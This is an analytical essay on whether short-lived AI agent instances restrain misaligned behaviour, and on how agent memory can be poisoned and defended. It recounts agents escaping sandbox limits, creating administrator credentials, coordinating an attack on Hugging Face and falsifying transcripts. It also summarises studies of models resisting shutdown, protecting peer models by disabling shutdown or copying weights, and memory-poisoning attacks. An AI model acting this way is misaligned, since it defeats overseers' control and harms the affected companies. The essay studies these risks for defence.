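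An agent stops once it submits its answer, so it normally learns nothing about how the scorer treats that answer. Several agents left programs running to report on the scoring to the board after they had ended, although the reports could benefit only other agents. Many attempts failed, but at least one gave the remaining agents a detail of how the scorer ran. These programs needed the container to keep running, with access to the store, after the agent had finished. In an invoice company, the dispatcher would prevent this by tearing down each container promptly when its agent finishes.

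The containers also reset occasionally, for reasons the agents never fully understood. A reset could return an agent to an earlier state and erase its recent memory, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending. Others seem to have started backing up their notes on the board so that a reset would not destroy them.

The agents improved the board for their successors. On 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another, and some agents responded by signing important messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice.

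In a separate test on 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store. They used these to regain administrator rights. OpenAI notes that the agents did not need to keep a program hidden in the store, because they could create new administrator credentials whenever they wanted. A short expiry time gives little protection once an agent can issue its own credentials.

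On 20 July OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages. Deleting the agents' containers would not have removed the accounts or the sections.

### Agents with little time left

Limited budgets affected how the agents divided the work. Some of their experiments were likely to crash the agent that ran them or make it fail its task. The main organiser appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run these experiments.

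In one case, an agent agreed to such an experiment and then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had already lost its own chance of a good score and that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent decided to go ahead, but Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that it did. In another case, a volunteer tried to trigger a container reset and never reported back, and its run had ended. Over the next ten minutes, the others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned one another not to repeat the test.

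Some volunteers were short of time, but one had a very large budget left and worried about giving up its chance until other agents convinced it. It reasoned that its prospects were already close to nothing because it had seen a flag improperly. A company therefore can't assume that an instance near the end of its run has no reason to take risks, particularly if it can pass the results to others.

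### When the organisers' runs ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. An AI analysis had identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all eleven were gone by early that day. Activity directed at Hugging Face then fell considerably.

This is the best evidence in the case that ending runs limits harm, but it is hard to interpret. Wijk and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the missing agents and partly to a lack of useful results about the scorer. They do not know why the runs stopped, but they suspect that an outside process killed them, because the agents had not discussed any point at which many budgets would run out together.

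The attack also continued without its coordinators. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents downloaded Hugging Face's private source code at 00:50 on 13 July, almost a day after the mass exit. The remaining agents could still use the board, including the credentials and tools that the others had posted there. If OpenAI had ended the same runs and also closed the store, the remaining agents would have lost most of what they shared, apart from files that some agents had passed through outside services.

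### Task-scoped runs that lasted for days

Each agent had a single task, but some had budgets large enough to run for many days. An agent with a solvable task could stop when it found the answer, while one with an impossible task could continue until its budget ran out, which gave it more time to explore its surroundings.

OpenAI gave the agents different amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its products allow. It found that agents given more reasoning were more likely to probe their sandboxes and eventually join the board. A tighter limit would probably have kept some of them away from the board, but it would also have weakened the test, which was meant to show what the models could achieve with a great deal of effort.

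A company that processes invoices has less reason to allow such long runs. Some of its tasks will also be impossible, such as matching a bill to a purchase order that nobody created. The company can set a time limit of a few minutes and accept "no match found" as a valid result. The instance can then finish without searching other systems for the missing order.

### What the main model may have learned in training

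About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it while the first board existed and agents could reach the internet through the store. The other agents used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI ran here with reduced safeguards.

Erasing the store on 6 July therefore may not have removed every effect of the first board. The agents that restarted on 7 July had new containers and could not read the old messages, but a new container does not change an agent's weights, which could have carried over a habit of looking for other agents.

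After the incident, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found some support for this explanation. Agents in training had sometimes left notes in shared systems, often as a memory aid or to test the system. Other agents found the notes and inferred that they were not alone. In rare cases, training then reinforced the use of these improvised channels. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, increased sharply. Attempts to probe systems outside the task also became more common. OpenAI believes the behaviour came from training with an official collaboration tool, which had taught its models that working with other agents is beneficial.

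Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this, because the independent inquiry did not cover how training shaped the agents. On 8 July, agents separately started two boards within hours, as one would expect if they had learned a habit. But capable models with impossible tasks and the same writable storage might also have done this without such training.

### Limits of the independent inquiry

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out or check its claims. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the account of the first board, the activity inside its systems on 19 July and the remedies.

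The inquiry had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Three people could not read them in the time available, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

The records also had gaps. Wijk and colleagues estimate that container resets erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after they found the board. Other transcripts ended too early, and overall the inquiry had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Agents had held administrator rights over the store before the board was copied on 20 July, but the investigators think deletions are unlikely to have affected their findings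 much.

Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, but Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions, which clearly told each agent to use only the specified flaw. A misunderstanding of the task is therefore unlikely to explain the attack.

Neither report compares these agents with similar ones that had no shared storage, so it is unknown how much of the attack depended on that storage. The conditions were also unusual, since the tests involved hacking, many tasks were impossible, and thousands of copies were working on similar problems. In a test OpenAI devised afterwards, its models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and harness from its products. The result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself, but it suggests an ordinary invoice agent would behave this way much less often.

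### OpenAI's changes to isolation

OpenAI first closed the channel. From 20 July it required a microVM for every run in the research container service and initially allowed no outgoing network access. It blocked the package store and later removed it from the service.

The new design assumes that an agent may take over any single container, service or machine. OpenAI plans several layers of protection for high-risk runs:

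- Untrusted code runs in a virtual machine that restricts access to the host.
- The sandbox and the surrounding group of machines each have their own network controls, so a failure in one does not disable the other.
- Technical controls prevent a run from changing its own network limits.
- Runs can't reach the internet, either directly or through another service, except for a service that provides cached pages for particular work.
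- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces any supporting service that the runs can still reach.

The change to supporting services is the most relevant to this case because the agents could write to the board from inside their containers. OpenAI's plan does not specify whether future runs may share writable storage. An invoice company should make its package library read-only for the instances, as with any shared cache. It should also prevent the instances from seeing one another's downloads, because that is how the agents at OpenAI first noticed one another.

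OpenAI is also expanding the software that checks its agents' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. It says the system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It has not published a test of that claim, and an alert helps only if someone then stops the run. In June the responders found the board within days of the agents first gaining administrator rights, but the test continued. Under the new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

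## Whether a short life restrains a misaligned model

A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The fault is in the weights, so an invoice instance could misbehave even if every email it reads is honest. Teardown looks like a strong restraint on such a model, and the argument for it has three premises:

1. Serious long-range harm needs a plan that continues from one task to the next.
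2. Only stored state can carry such a plan.
3. Teardown removes the stored state.

If all three premises are true, ephemeral instances can't pursue such plans. For example, a model that tends to divert company money would have to move small amounts over many months to escape notice, remember the receiving account and keep its false explanations consistent. An instance that handles one bill and passes nothing on to later instances could not do this. The argument is sound for that kind of fraud, but each premise has exceptions.

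### Harm that fits in one task

A misaligned model can do some kinds of harm within a single task. An instance with broad access could copy the whole supplier table in a few minutes or pay one very large false bill, and deleting the instance afterwards would not undo the harm. Tasks are also getting longer. AWS now offers sessions of up to fourteen days, and some of OpenAI's runs in July 2026 lasted for days. A fourteen-day session is long enough for a model to carry out a week-long plan, and it also gives the model time to drift from its assigned goal.

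A defender of the argument can answer that the first premise concerns only long-range harm, and that other measures deal with short-range harm. Narrow permissions limit what an instance can do in one task, and a short time limit keeps the task from becoming long-range. These measures work for invoices, where five minutes is enough, but less well for an audit that takes a week and needs wide access to the records.

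### Copies that reach the same plan

A plan doesn't have to be stored if every instance can work it out again. Forty invoice instances with the same weights are close to forty copies of one decision-maker. If the model tends to approve doubtful bills from a certain kind of supplier, each copy does so without communicating with the others. The company may then overpay thousands of times in a year, even though no copy has a plan that lasts longer than four minutes.

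In 2019, Drexler asked whether AI systems that check one another's answers might collude. He thought collusion was easier among a few similar systems that share a history and make repeated decisions in view of one another than among many different systems that each make a single decision the others can't observe. Ephemeral instances meet most of the conditions that make collusion harder, since they are numerous, have no memory of earlier tasks and work in separate sandboxes. But Drexler's proposal also relied on diverse systems, some with opposing objectives, and copies of one model provide very little diversity.

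Identical copies still have trouble carrying out steps in order. Suppose a fraud has three steps: create a false supplier, wait a month, then pay it. A new instance starts with no information about whether another copy has already taken the first step. It has to look for evidence, such as an entry in the supplier list, which is stored state. The second premise therefore holds for plans in which later steps depend on earlier ones, but not for harm that builds up from many identical acts.

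Copies of a model may also be unusually good at reading such signs. An instance could recognise a fake supplier in the company's database because it would have invented the same one, while a human reviewer would see an ordinary record. Instances could then pass on the plan through the database without leaving a message for a reviewer to find.

### One thousand instances

Suppose the company runs 1,000 instances, and each has a probability of 0.001 of serious misbehaviour. The expected number of cases is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, however the instances are related. If they are independent, the chance of at least one case is

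$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

If they are perfectly correlated, there is a 99.9% chance that none misbehaves and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 do so together.

Failures in real instances are probably partly correlated, because the instances share weights but read different bills. Suppose there is a 0.01 probability that the current version of the model has a hidden fault. If it does, each instance misbehaves with probability 0.1. If it doesn't, none misbehaves. The probability that any given instance misbehaves is still 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

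| Relation between instances | Expected cases | At least one | Ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 63% | About 1 in 9 million |
| Possible shared fault | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Perfectly correlated | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The variance of the number of cases $X$ shows the same difference. With $n$ instances, probability $p$ and correlation $\rho$ between any two of them,

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = np(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

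The standard deviation is about 1 if the instances are independent, 10 with the possible shared fault ($\rho \approx 0.1$), and 32 if they are perfectly correlated. The spread matters because a company might not survive a hundred bad payments in one afternoon, even if it could easily absorb one.

Resetting the instances does not change these figures, because each new instance has the same weights and therefore the same disposition. The fault will keep appearing unless someone changes the model or blocks the inputs that trigger it.

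A shared fault is at least easier to find in advance. If the model in the middle row has the fault, 50 independent test runs will reveal it with probability $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%. But this figure holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment.

### Weights as a carrier

Files, shared services and outside effects can all survive teardown, so the third premise is true only of what is inside the sandbox. The weights survive too, and a developer can change them by training on records of past runs.

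In his 2019 report, Drexler described this kind of pooled learning in self-driving cars. The manufacturer collects experience from all the cars, trains the software centrally and sends out an update. $N$ cars gather a given amount of experience in $1/N$ of the time one car would take. A developer of language models can do the same with agent transcripts. If an instance gets a high score by deceiving the scorer, and the developer trains on that run, the deception can become more likely in thousands of later instances. OpenAI, for example, found that training sometimes reinforced improvised messages between agents.

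Models can also apply what they learn in training to situations very different from the training examples. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment on self-preservation, which it defines as treating the model's own continued operation as worth preserving. Each training example was a single question and answer. In one, the model answers "Are you alive?" by saying that it is not biologically alive, but that shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers then tested the trained models in 36 scenarios of up to eight turns, involving events such as shutdown or replacement. Training on answers like this produced the strongest self-preserving behaviour. The researchers taught the trait deliberately, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary training produces it.

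Weights carry information more slowly and less precisely than a file does. An instance can't write to them during its task, and the developer chooses which transcripts to train on. Drexler notes that central training also lets the developer test an update before releasing it. A habit of approving doubtful bills might survive training, but a fraudulent account number from a single transcript probably would not. Weights can therefore pass on a tendency more easily than a detailed plan, but a tendency is enough for identical copies to repeat the same harm.

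### Drexler's case for bounded services

These objections matter only if a model has harmful tendencies or long-range goals. Drexler argues that AI services have no natural reason to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

Worry about a drive for self-preservation usually starts from instrumental convergence, the thesis, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that many different final goals would give an agent reason to keep itself running and acquire resources. Drexler replied in 2019 that this applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration, whereas practical tasks are, or can be, bounded in both. A translation system, however intelligent, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it has received. For a task like this, or like paying one invoice, self-preservation would waste resources, and developers can train systems to avoid waste, including planning unrelated to the task.

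Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, also argues that evolution selected among whole organisms, and those that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so every surviving species has a drive to stay alive. Training instead adjusts a model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, and developers don't optimise for the system's own persistence. Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing. A pooled update can pass on knowledge and habits without any individual system benefiting from staying in existence. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, similarly argues that current systems lack the fixed drives of evolved creatures and do nothing until someone makes a request.

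Drexler allows that self-preserving behaviour is possible. Language models learn from text by people who value their lives and seek power, and they may reproduce those patterns when the context suggests them. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, and commercial pressure can also produce goal-directed behaviour. Drexler calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on conditions that developers can change. This is a large qualification, since current agents learn from human text and developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning.

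### Ngo's reply

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubts that bounded services will remain competitive. He argues that many complex tasks don't divide into separate parts, and gives his own essay as an example. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

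Ngo also expects that the first strongly superhuman general system will probably be an agent trained in an open-ended way, perhaps in simulated worlds. Giving that agent a small task would not make it the kind of bounded system that Drexler describes. This point has held up in one respect, because an invoice instance in 2026 runs on a general model that can do far more than process invoices, and its abilities and dispositions come from much broader training.

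His third objection concerns the system that coordinates the others. An overseer that combines many services to carry out complex plans would need a broad understanding of the world and would probably have to work over very long periods. If it had a harmful goal, it could pursue that goal through the bounded services. For example, if the invoice company replaced its dispatcher with a model that decided for months which tasks to create, that model could pursue a harmful plan throughout that time, and destroying each invoice instance on time would not restrain it.

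Drexler would divide the overseer's work as well. Some systems would propose plans, people would choose among them, other systems would carry out limited tasks, and a further group would assess the results. Ngo predicts pressure to remove the people, because a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice only slows the company down. The combined system might then receive an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler considers this dangerous too. Ngo also thinks superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a single unbounded agent, so they disagree largely about whether companies will keep choosing services.

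Drexler has said relatively little about that choice. Even a sympathetic overview, *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, says he leaves open the question of in what circumstances people would want agents. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* goes further than Ngo and links skill at long tasks to goal-seeking behaviour itself. A commenter on that essay accepts that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time, unless a prompt or the surrounding software tries to produce them. If so, the surrounding software matters as much as the model, because a company that runs its agent in an endless loop with a list of goals supplies some of the persistence that Drexler says training leaves out.

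Drexler has the better case for invoices, because each one is a separate task with a clear end. Ngo's objections are stronger for work such as managing a company's finances over a year.

### Do models resist being shut down?

Early tests suggested that models have a general tendency to resist shutdown, which would be unexpected if training doesn't favour a system's own persistence. *Existential Indifference* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, that ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Several models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of trials when explicitly told not to.

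Researchers have since questioned what such results mean. Rajamanoharan and Nanda suggested in 2025 that conflicting instructions might explain the behaviour. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Google DeepMind traced much of the scheming in earlier tests to prompts that stressed how important the goal was. Without that language, sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared.

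*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models in more ordinary conditions. It inserted a request to stop at ten points in each of a set of records of programming and computer tasks, and let the model check whether the request carried a genuine signature. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of tasks, 3.6% on a second and 1.4% on a set of real developers' conversations. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate on any set, 11.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Fable 5 stayed at or below 1.1% on every set.

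Without the signature check, Fable 5's rate on the second set rose from 0% to 23%. It also ignored 31 of 32 false stop requests that Biyani and colleagues planted in files, while Gemini obeyed 26 of 32. A model that can't verify a request may therefore refuse a real one for the same reason it resists a prompt injection.

When models gave a reason for continuing, they often cited suspicion of the request or unfinished work. Kimi K3 verified one request and still asked for a delay because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted". This complicates Drexler's point about bounded tasks, because a system with no use for self-preservation after its task is over may still have a reason to keep running until then.

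The dispatcher carries out teardown, so the model doesn't have to cooperate. The refusal rates matter more for systems that ask the model to end its own work or give it access to the teardown controls.

### A preference that differs by model

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested for self-preservation without asking about it directly in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave each model the test scores of an existing system and a slightly better replacement, and asked whether to upgrade. The model answered once as the existing system and once as the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which the model recommended keeping the existing system when it played that system, but recommended upgrading when it played the replacement.

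The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and most of the 23 models scored above 40%. For most models with repeated runs, the rate varied by only a few percentage points between runs, so it appears to be a property of the model that starting a new instance would not change. The figures don't show whether copies of a model made the same choice in the same scenario, which the correlation in the earlier calculation measures.

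Telling the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that the replacement was a fine-tuned version of the old system lowered the rate from 33.2% to 16.7%, and telling it that this was an evaluation lowered the rate to 19.7%. The first result suggests that a model might accept teardown more readily if its successor has the same weights, although Migliarini and colleagues didn't test this. The second is a reason to distrust the 50 test runs in the earlier calculation.

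The scenarios are artificial, and a model told to speak for a system may just be playing the role. A low rate also has more than one explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement even by some systems with lower scores. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) makes the general point that choosing to continue in a test doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive. The OpenAI agents that gave up their own runs to help others are evidence against a simple survival drive.

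### Protecting other instances

Models may also protect one another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to do jobs that would lead to another model's shutdown, such as marking its work or clearing the server that held its weights. Nobody told them to protect the other model, but all eight sometimes did, for example by inflating marks, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying the weights elsewhere. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the other model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a good working history. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present and 1% when it was alone.

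A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found the same effect in five of the models, though its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a poor mark. The four models tested protected the human about as strongly as they protected the AI. The behaviour therefore doesn't seem to be a special loyalty among AI systems, and reluctance to harm a colleague could explain it equally well.

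Further training changed the type of misconduct more than its overall rate. In a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, the combined rate across four kinds of misconduct went from 16.3 to 17.5 and then 15.1 percentage points over three stages of training. Behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0 while copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, so a developer that tracked only copying would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

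The models learned about their working history from files, prompts or stored memory, and a good history strengthened the effect. An ephemeral design can withhold that history. For example, when one invoice instance checks another's ledger entry, the dispatcher can give the checking instance the bill, the purchase order and the entry, but leave out which instance wrote the entry and what will happen to that instance. This should weaken the effect but probably not remove it, because the models also gave some protection to systems they had worked badly with.

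## What fresh starts cost, and designs that keep some memory

An ephemeral design discards useful history along with the dangerous kind. Suppose Maria tells the instance handling Monday's invoices that a courier's fuel surcharge belongs under freight. If nothing saves the correction, Tuesday's instance will make the same mistake and she will have to correct it again.

Resets also take time and money. A new instance has to install its tools, reread the company's accounting rules and find out what earlier instances have done. *FAME* (2026), which describes a system for running agents as stateless cloud functions, explains that when a job takes several turns, a later turn may fail because it lacks the output of an earlier one, or it may repeat the earlier tool calls and fill its context with the same material again.

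Set-up time matters most in long projects. If a programming project takes forty sessions and each begins with ten minutes of installation, the agent spends almost seven hours on set-up, compared with ten minutes on a machine that is kept between sessions. Snapshots can save much of this time, but they don't give the new instance what the last one learned.

### Fly.io's argument for persistent machines

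In January 2026 Kurt Mackey, chief executive of the hosting company Fly.io, wrote in *Code And Let Live* that "ephemeral sandboxes are obsolete". He was launching a product called Sprites, and he admits in the article that he is trying to sell something. Sprites are virtual machines that start in one or two seconds, sleep when idle and keep their files until the customer deletes them.

Mackey's main complaint is that agents have to keep rebuilding their environment. Human programmers don't set up a new computer for every change they make, and he sees no reason why agents should. He also thinks that disposable sandboxes force companies into awkward workarounds, such as running databases outside the sandbox because files inside it may not persist, and having agents write "plan files" to carry information from one session to the next. He guesses that 99% of agent runs need less than fifteen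 minutes, but some jobs, such as testing examples one by one against a live service, exceed the usual time limits. An agent that stays on the machine where its program runs can also read the program's error logs and repair faults as users encounter them.

These are advantages for programming, although Mackey gives no figures for the time saved. Sprites also have checkpoints, which restore a broken machine to an earlier state in about a second. Restoring a checkpoint can't get back data that a malicious program has already sent out, and if the customer made the checkpoint after the program arrived, restoring it brings the program back.

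The developer Simon Willison, some of whose work Fly.io sponsors, describes how a Sprite signs Claude Code in to the user's account on the first run and lets later runs continue from there. This is convenient, but it leaves a working login on the machine between tasks.

### How much memory helps in tests

Most measurements of the benefit of memory come from programming. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) let five memory systems learn from earlier tasks in real software projects, then gave Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, a new task from the same project. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory, the best memory system raised its success rate from 35.3% to 42.6%.

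Memory also made the agent fail some tasks it could otherwise do. On 50 tasks it usually solved, its success rate fell from 94.0% without memory to an average of 93.3% with memory covering the longest histories. Chen, Liu and colleagues traced 115 failures to agents that followed an old solution without checking whether it fitted, most often by applying it to the wrong part of the program. Unrelated history tended to make such failures more common.

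They also gave the agent complete transcripts of the earlier tasks. It then needed about 34% fewer steps, because it could see which files its predecessor had opened and which attempts had failed. But it read up to 33 million input tokens per task, compared with about 6 million for agents using the memory systems.

In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) found that memory reduced cost more clearly than it improved success. Their system condenses each finished run into a short document on how the agent located, understood, fixed and checked the fault. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the share of solved tasks from 24.9% to 27.6%, a difference that chance could explain. Cost fell by 17%, and the average time per task fell from 11.9 to 8.8 minutes. Ordinary summaries and full transcripts didn't improve success, even when they came from the most relevant earlier task. The system's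 memory helped mid-range models but was a net drawback for the strongest ones.

*Memorix* (2026) used the same 99 tasks with a different agent and reports that every memory system beat having none, so the benefit seems to depend on the agent. In *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), running a small coding agent twice on the same task changed the outcome about one time in five, so a difference of a few tasks in a single comparison could easily be due to chance.

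The evidence on project notes is just as mixed. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that a notes file cut average completion time by 20%, from 163 to 130 seconds. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that such files consistently increased cost and the number of steps, with no significant gain in success. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no gain in correctness, although one way of supplying the notes reduced wasted test runs.

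Overall, memory has given coding agents modest and unreliable gains. One possible reason is that a software project's code and tests already record much of its history. A fresh invoice instance likewise has the accounting system's records, so the company needs to save only what that system leaves out, such as Maria's correction.

### Disposable workers with a separate history

Many designs therefore end the agent but keep the history elsewhere. Infosys' *Disposable Intelligence*, an engineer's account of a customer support prototype, illustrates why. The prototype created a specialist agent for each request and ended it afterwards. When a customer asked about an order and then, a few minutes later, asked to change its delivery address, the second agent had no record of the first request.

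The engineer, Praveen Manjunath, considered keeping the agents running longer, but they would also have kept their memory and credentials longer. Instead, he moved the conversation history into the software that creates the agents, and each new agent received only the part relevant to its task.

For invoices, the dispatcher could request the supplier's approved bank account, any open disputes and any corrections from the finance team from a history service. The instance would receive those records but would not have permission to search the rest. When it finished, it could submit a new record, which the service would accept or reject.

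This moves the difficulty to the history service. If the service sends too little history, the instance makes mistakes. If it sends too much, the instance costs more to run and receives information it doesn't need. The service is also a persistent carrier, so attackers can try to poison it like any other.

The table shows how the service might treat different kinds of information.

| Information | Treatment | Reason |
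|---|---|---|
| Approved suppliers and their bank accounts | Keep in the accounting system, where only authorised staff can change them | Every payment depends on them |
| Maria's correction about fuel surcharges | Keep, with her name and the date | Later instances would repeat the mistake |
| Permission to pay one supplier without a purchase order this month | Delete at the end of the month | The exception is temporary |
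| Notes on a disputed bill | Delete after the dispute and any appeal | Other tasks don't need them |
| Instructions in a supplier's email | Never store as a rule | The supplier has no authority over the agent |
| Passwords and access tokens | Never store | Each task gets its own credential |

Some emails contain requests that the company may want to grant. If a supplier writes that its bank account has changed, the service can save this as an unverified request, with a link to the email. The old account stays in use until an employee confirms the change with the supplier.

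### The cost of remembering freely

Dash and colleagues compared Hermes with the more cautious OpenClaw and concluded in June 2026 that freer use of memory, which helps agents with long tasks, also makes them easier to poison. They measured only the attacks, so their results don't show how much less useful OpenClaw's caution makes it.

*Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) measured how memory affects both ordinary task performance and the success of attacks, varying one stage of the memory system at a time. As the agents stored more, their performance on ordinary tasks rose and then levelled off, while successful attacks stayed rare at first and then became much more common. A fairly strict rule on what to store may therefore keep much of the benefit. Retrieving more entries for each task increased both performance and successful attacks. Changing how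 the system managed its stored entries sometimes had a large effect on the success of attacks and almost none on ordinary tasks, so improving security doesn't always make agents less useful.

### Why filters at writing miss some attacks

A write filter checks each proposed entry before the system stores it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* proposes a filter called AM-Sentry, which puts every entry into a standard structure and then applies rules at one of three levels of strictness. This gives the filter something more definite to check than a general request to save whatever seems useful.

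Two of the four prompt-injection filters that Dash and colleagues tested flagged about half of the harmless inputs. Adapting the filters to memory attacks helped little, and it made PromptArmor slightly worse.

A better filter still has to judge an entry before anyone knows how an agent will use it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this difficulty with 1,227 cases and ten models. In the simplest kind of case, a single entry, such as a false address for a company's system, is harmful by itself. In the second kind, the attacker spreads the falsehood over several entries that each look harmless. An invoice agent's memory might say that a supplier has two bank accounts, that it is closing the older one, and that the newer one has a certain number. Together, these entries redirect the payment. In the third kind, an entry, such as a note to copy an outside address on the month-end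 report, does nothing until a particular task comes up.

The table shows how often the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted, in per cent.

| Defence | All cases | Single entry | Combined entries | Triggered entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Consistency check at writing | 20.1 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Language model as judge at writing | 17.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
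| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 52.4 | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
| Several defences together | 10.7 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

The consistency check stopped most attacks that used a single harmful entry but was much weaker against the other two kinds. Preferring reliable sources worked best against attacks that combined entries, probably because these fail if the agent retrieves only some of the entries. Using several defences together lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks only from 94.4% to 93.8%. But the attacks were the same for every defence, so an attacker who knew which defences a company used might do better.

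Gao, Xia and colleagues also calculated how much each entry contributed to the harm. Let $r$ be the agent's answer with all the retrieved entries, $r_{-i}$ its answer without entry $i$, and $d$ a measure of how far two answers differ. The influence of one entry, and the interaction between two, are

$$\Delta_i = d(r, r_{-i}), \qquad \Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - d(r, r_{-ij})$$

where $r_{-ij}$ is the answer without either entry. Suppose $d$ is 1 if the payment goes to a different account and 0 if it doesn't. If the fraud needs both entries, removing either one corrects the payment, and so does removing both. The interaction is then $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If only the first entry matters, it is $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. A write filter can't make this calculation, because the second entry and the payment request may not exist yet.

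Triggered entries had much more influence on the task that triggered them than on an ordinary task, with an average difference of 0.24. Even with write filters in place, 47% of the triggered entries got into memory, reached the agent and caused the harmful answer.

### Labels, separation and expiry

A company that keeps memory therefore needs controls that still apply after an entry is stored. Ding and colleagues propose asking six questions about each item: what authority it has, who and what it applies to, whether anyone can change it, where it came from, whether the company can undo its effects, and whether it is evidence, a preference or a command. Maria's correction and a supplier's email might use the same words about fuel surcharges, but they differ in authority and origin.

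The history service should keep these answers in separate, protected fields. If it summarises Maria's correction together with the supplier's email, the summary should carry the less trusted of their two labels. Dash and colleagues suggest using such labels to rank entries from untrusted sources lower or quarantine them.

Separating memory by user keeps one person's details out of another's work. Separating it by task can also improve accuracy. An instance paying the courier doesn't need the paper supplier's history, and unrelated history tended to increase mistakes in the tests by Chen, Liu and colleagues.

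Expiry dates need the same protection as labels. *MemSecBench* (2026) describes how a temporary instruction can become a permanent rule when the memory system loses the instruction's time limit. For example, a summary might shorten "pay this supplier without a purchase order until 31 October" to "this supplier doesn't need purchase orders". If the service stores the date in a separate field and deletes the record on that day, the agent doesn't have to notice that the exception has ended.

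### Checks at retrieval and rollback

The service can check an entry again when an instance requests it, this time against the specific task. It can refuse a record that belongs to another supplier or has expired. It can also examine the selected entries together, which may reveal that three individually harmless facts combine to specify a new bank account. A triggered instruction also becomes visible at this stage, because there is no approved reason to send a month-end report to an outside address. The last check belongs at the payment itself, in case the others fail.

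Rollback means removing a bad entry and undoing what followed from it. In the MemPoison tests, removing the responsible entries turned 89% to 96% of the harmful answers into correct ones, so removal works well if the company knows which entries to remove. The company also has to find the copies and summaries that later sessions made. *MemSecBench* tests whether a system can do this without losing the harmless memories it needs.

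Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the systems they surveyed. Restoring a whole machine from a checkpoint is simpler, but it also erases good work done since the checkpoint. To keep that work, the company needs a record linking each entry to its source, to later entries based on it and to the actions it influenced. It can then delete the entry containing the false bank account and list the payments sent to that account.

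Attackers could also exploit rollback. If someone tricked the company into restoring an old supplier record, the agent might pay an account that the supplier had closed for good reason.

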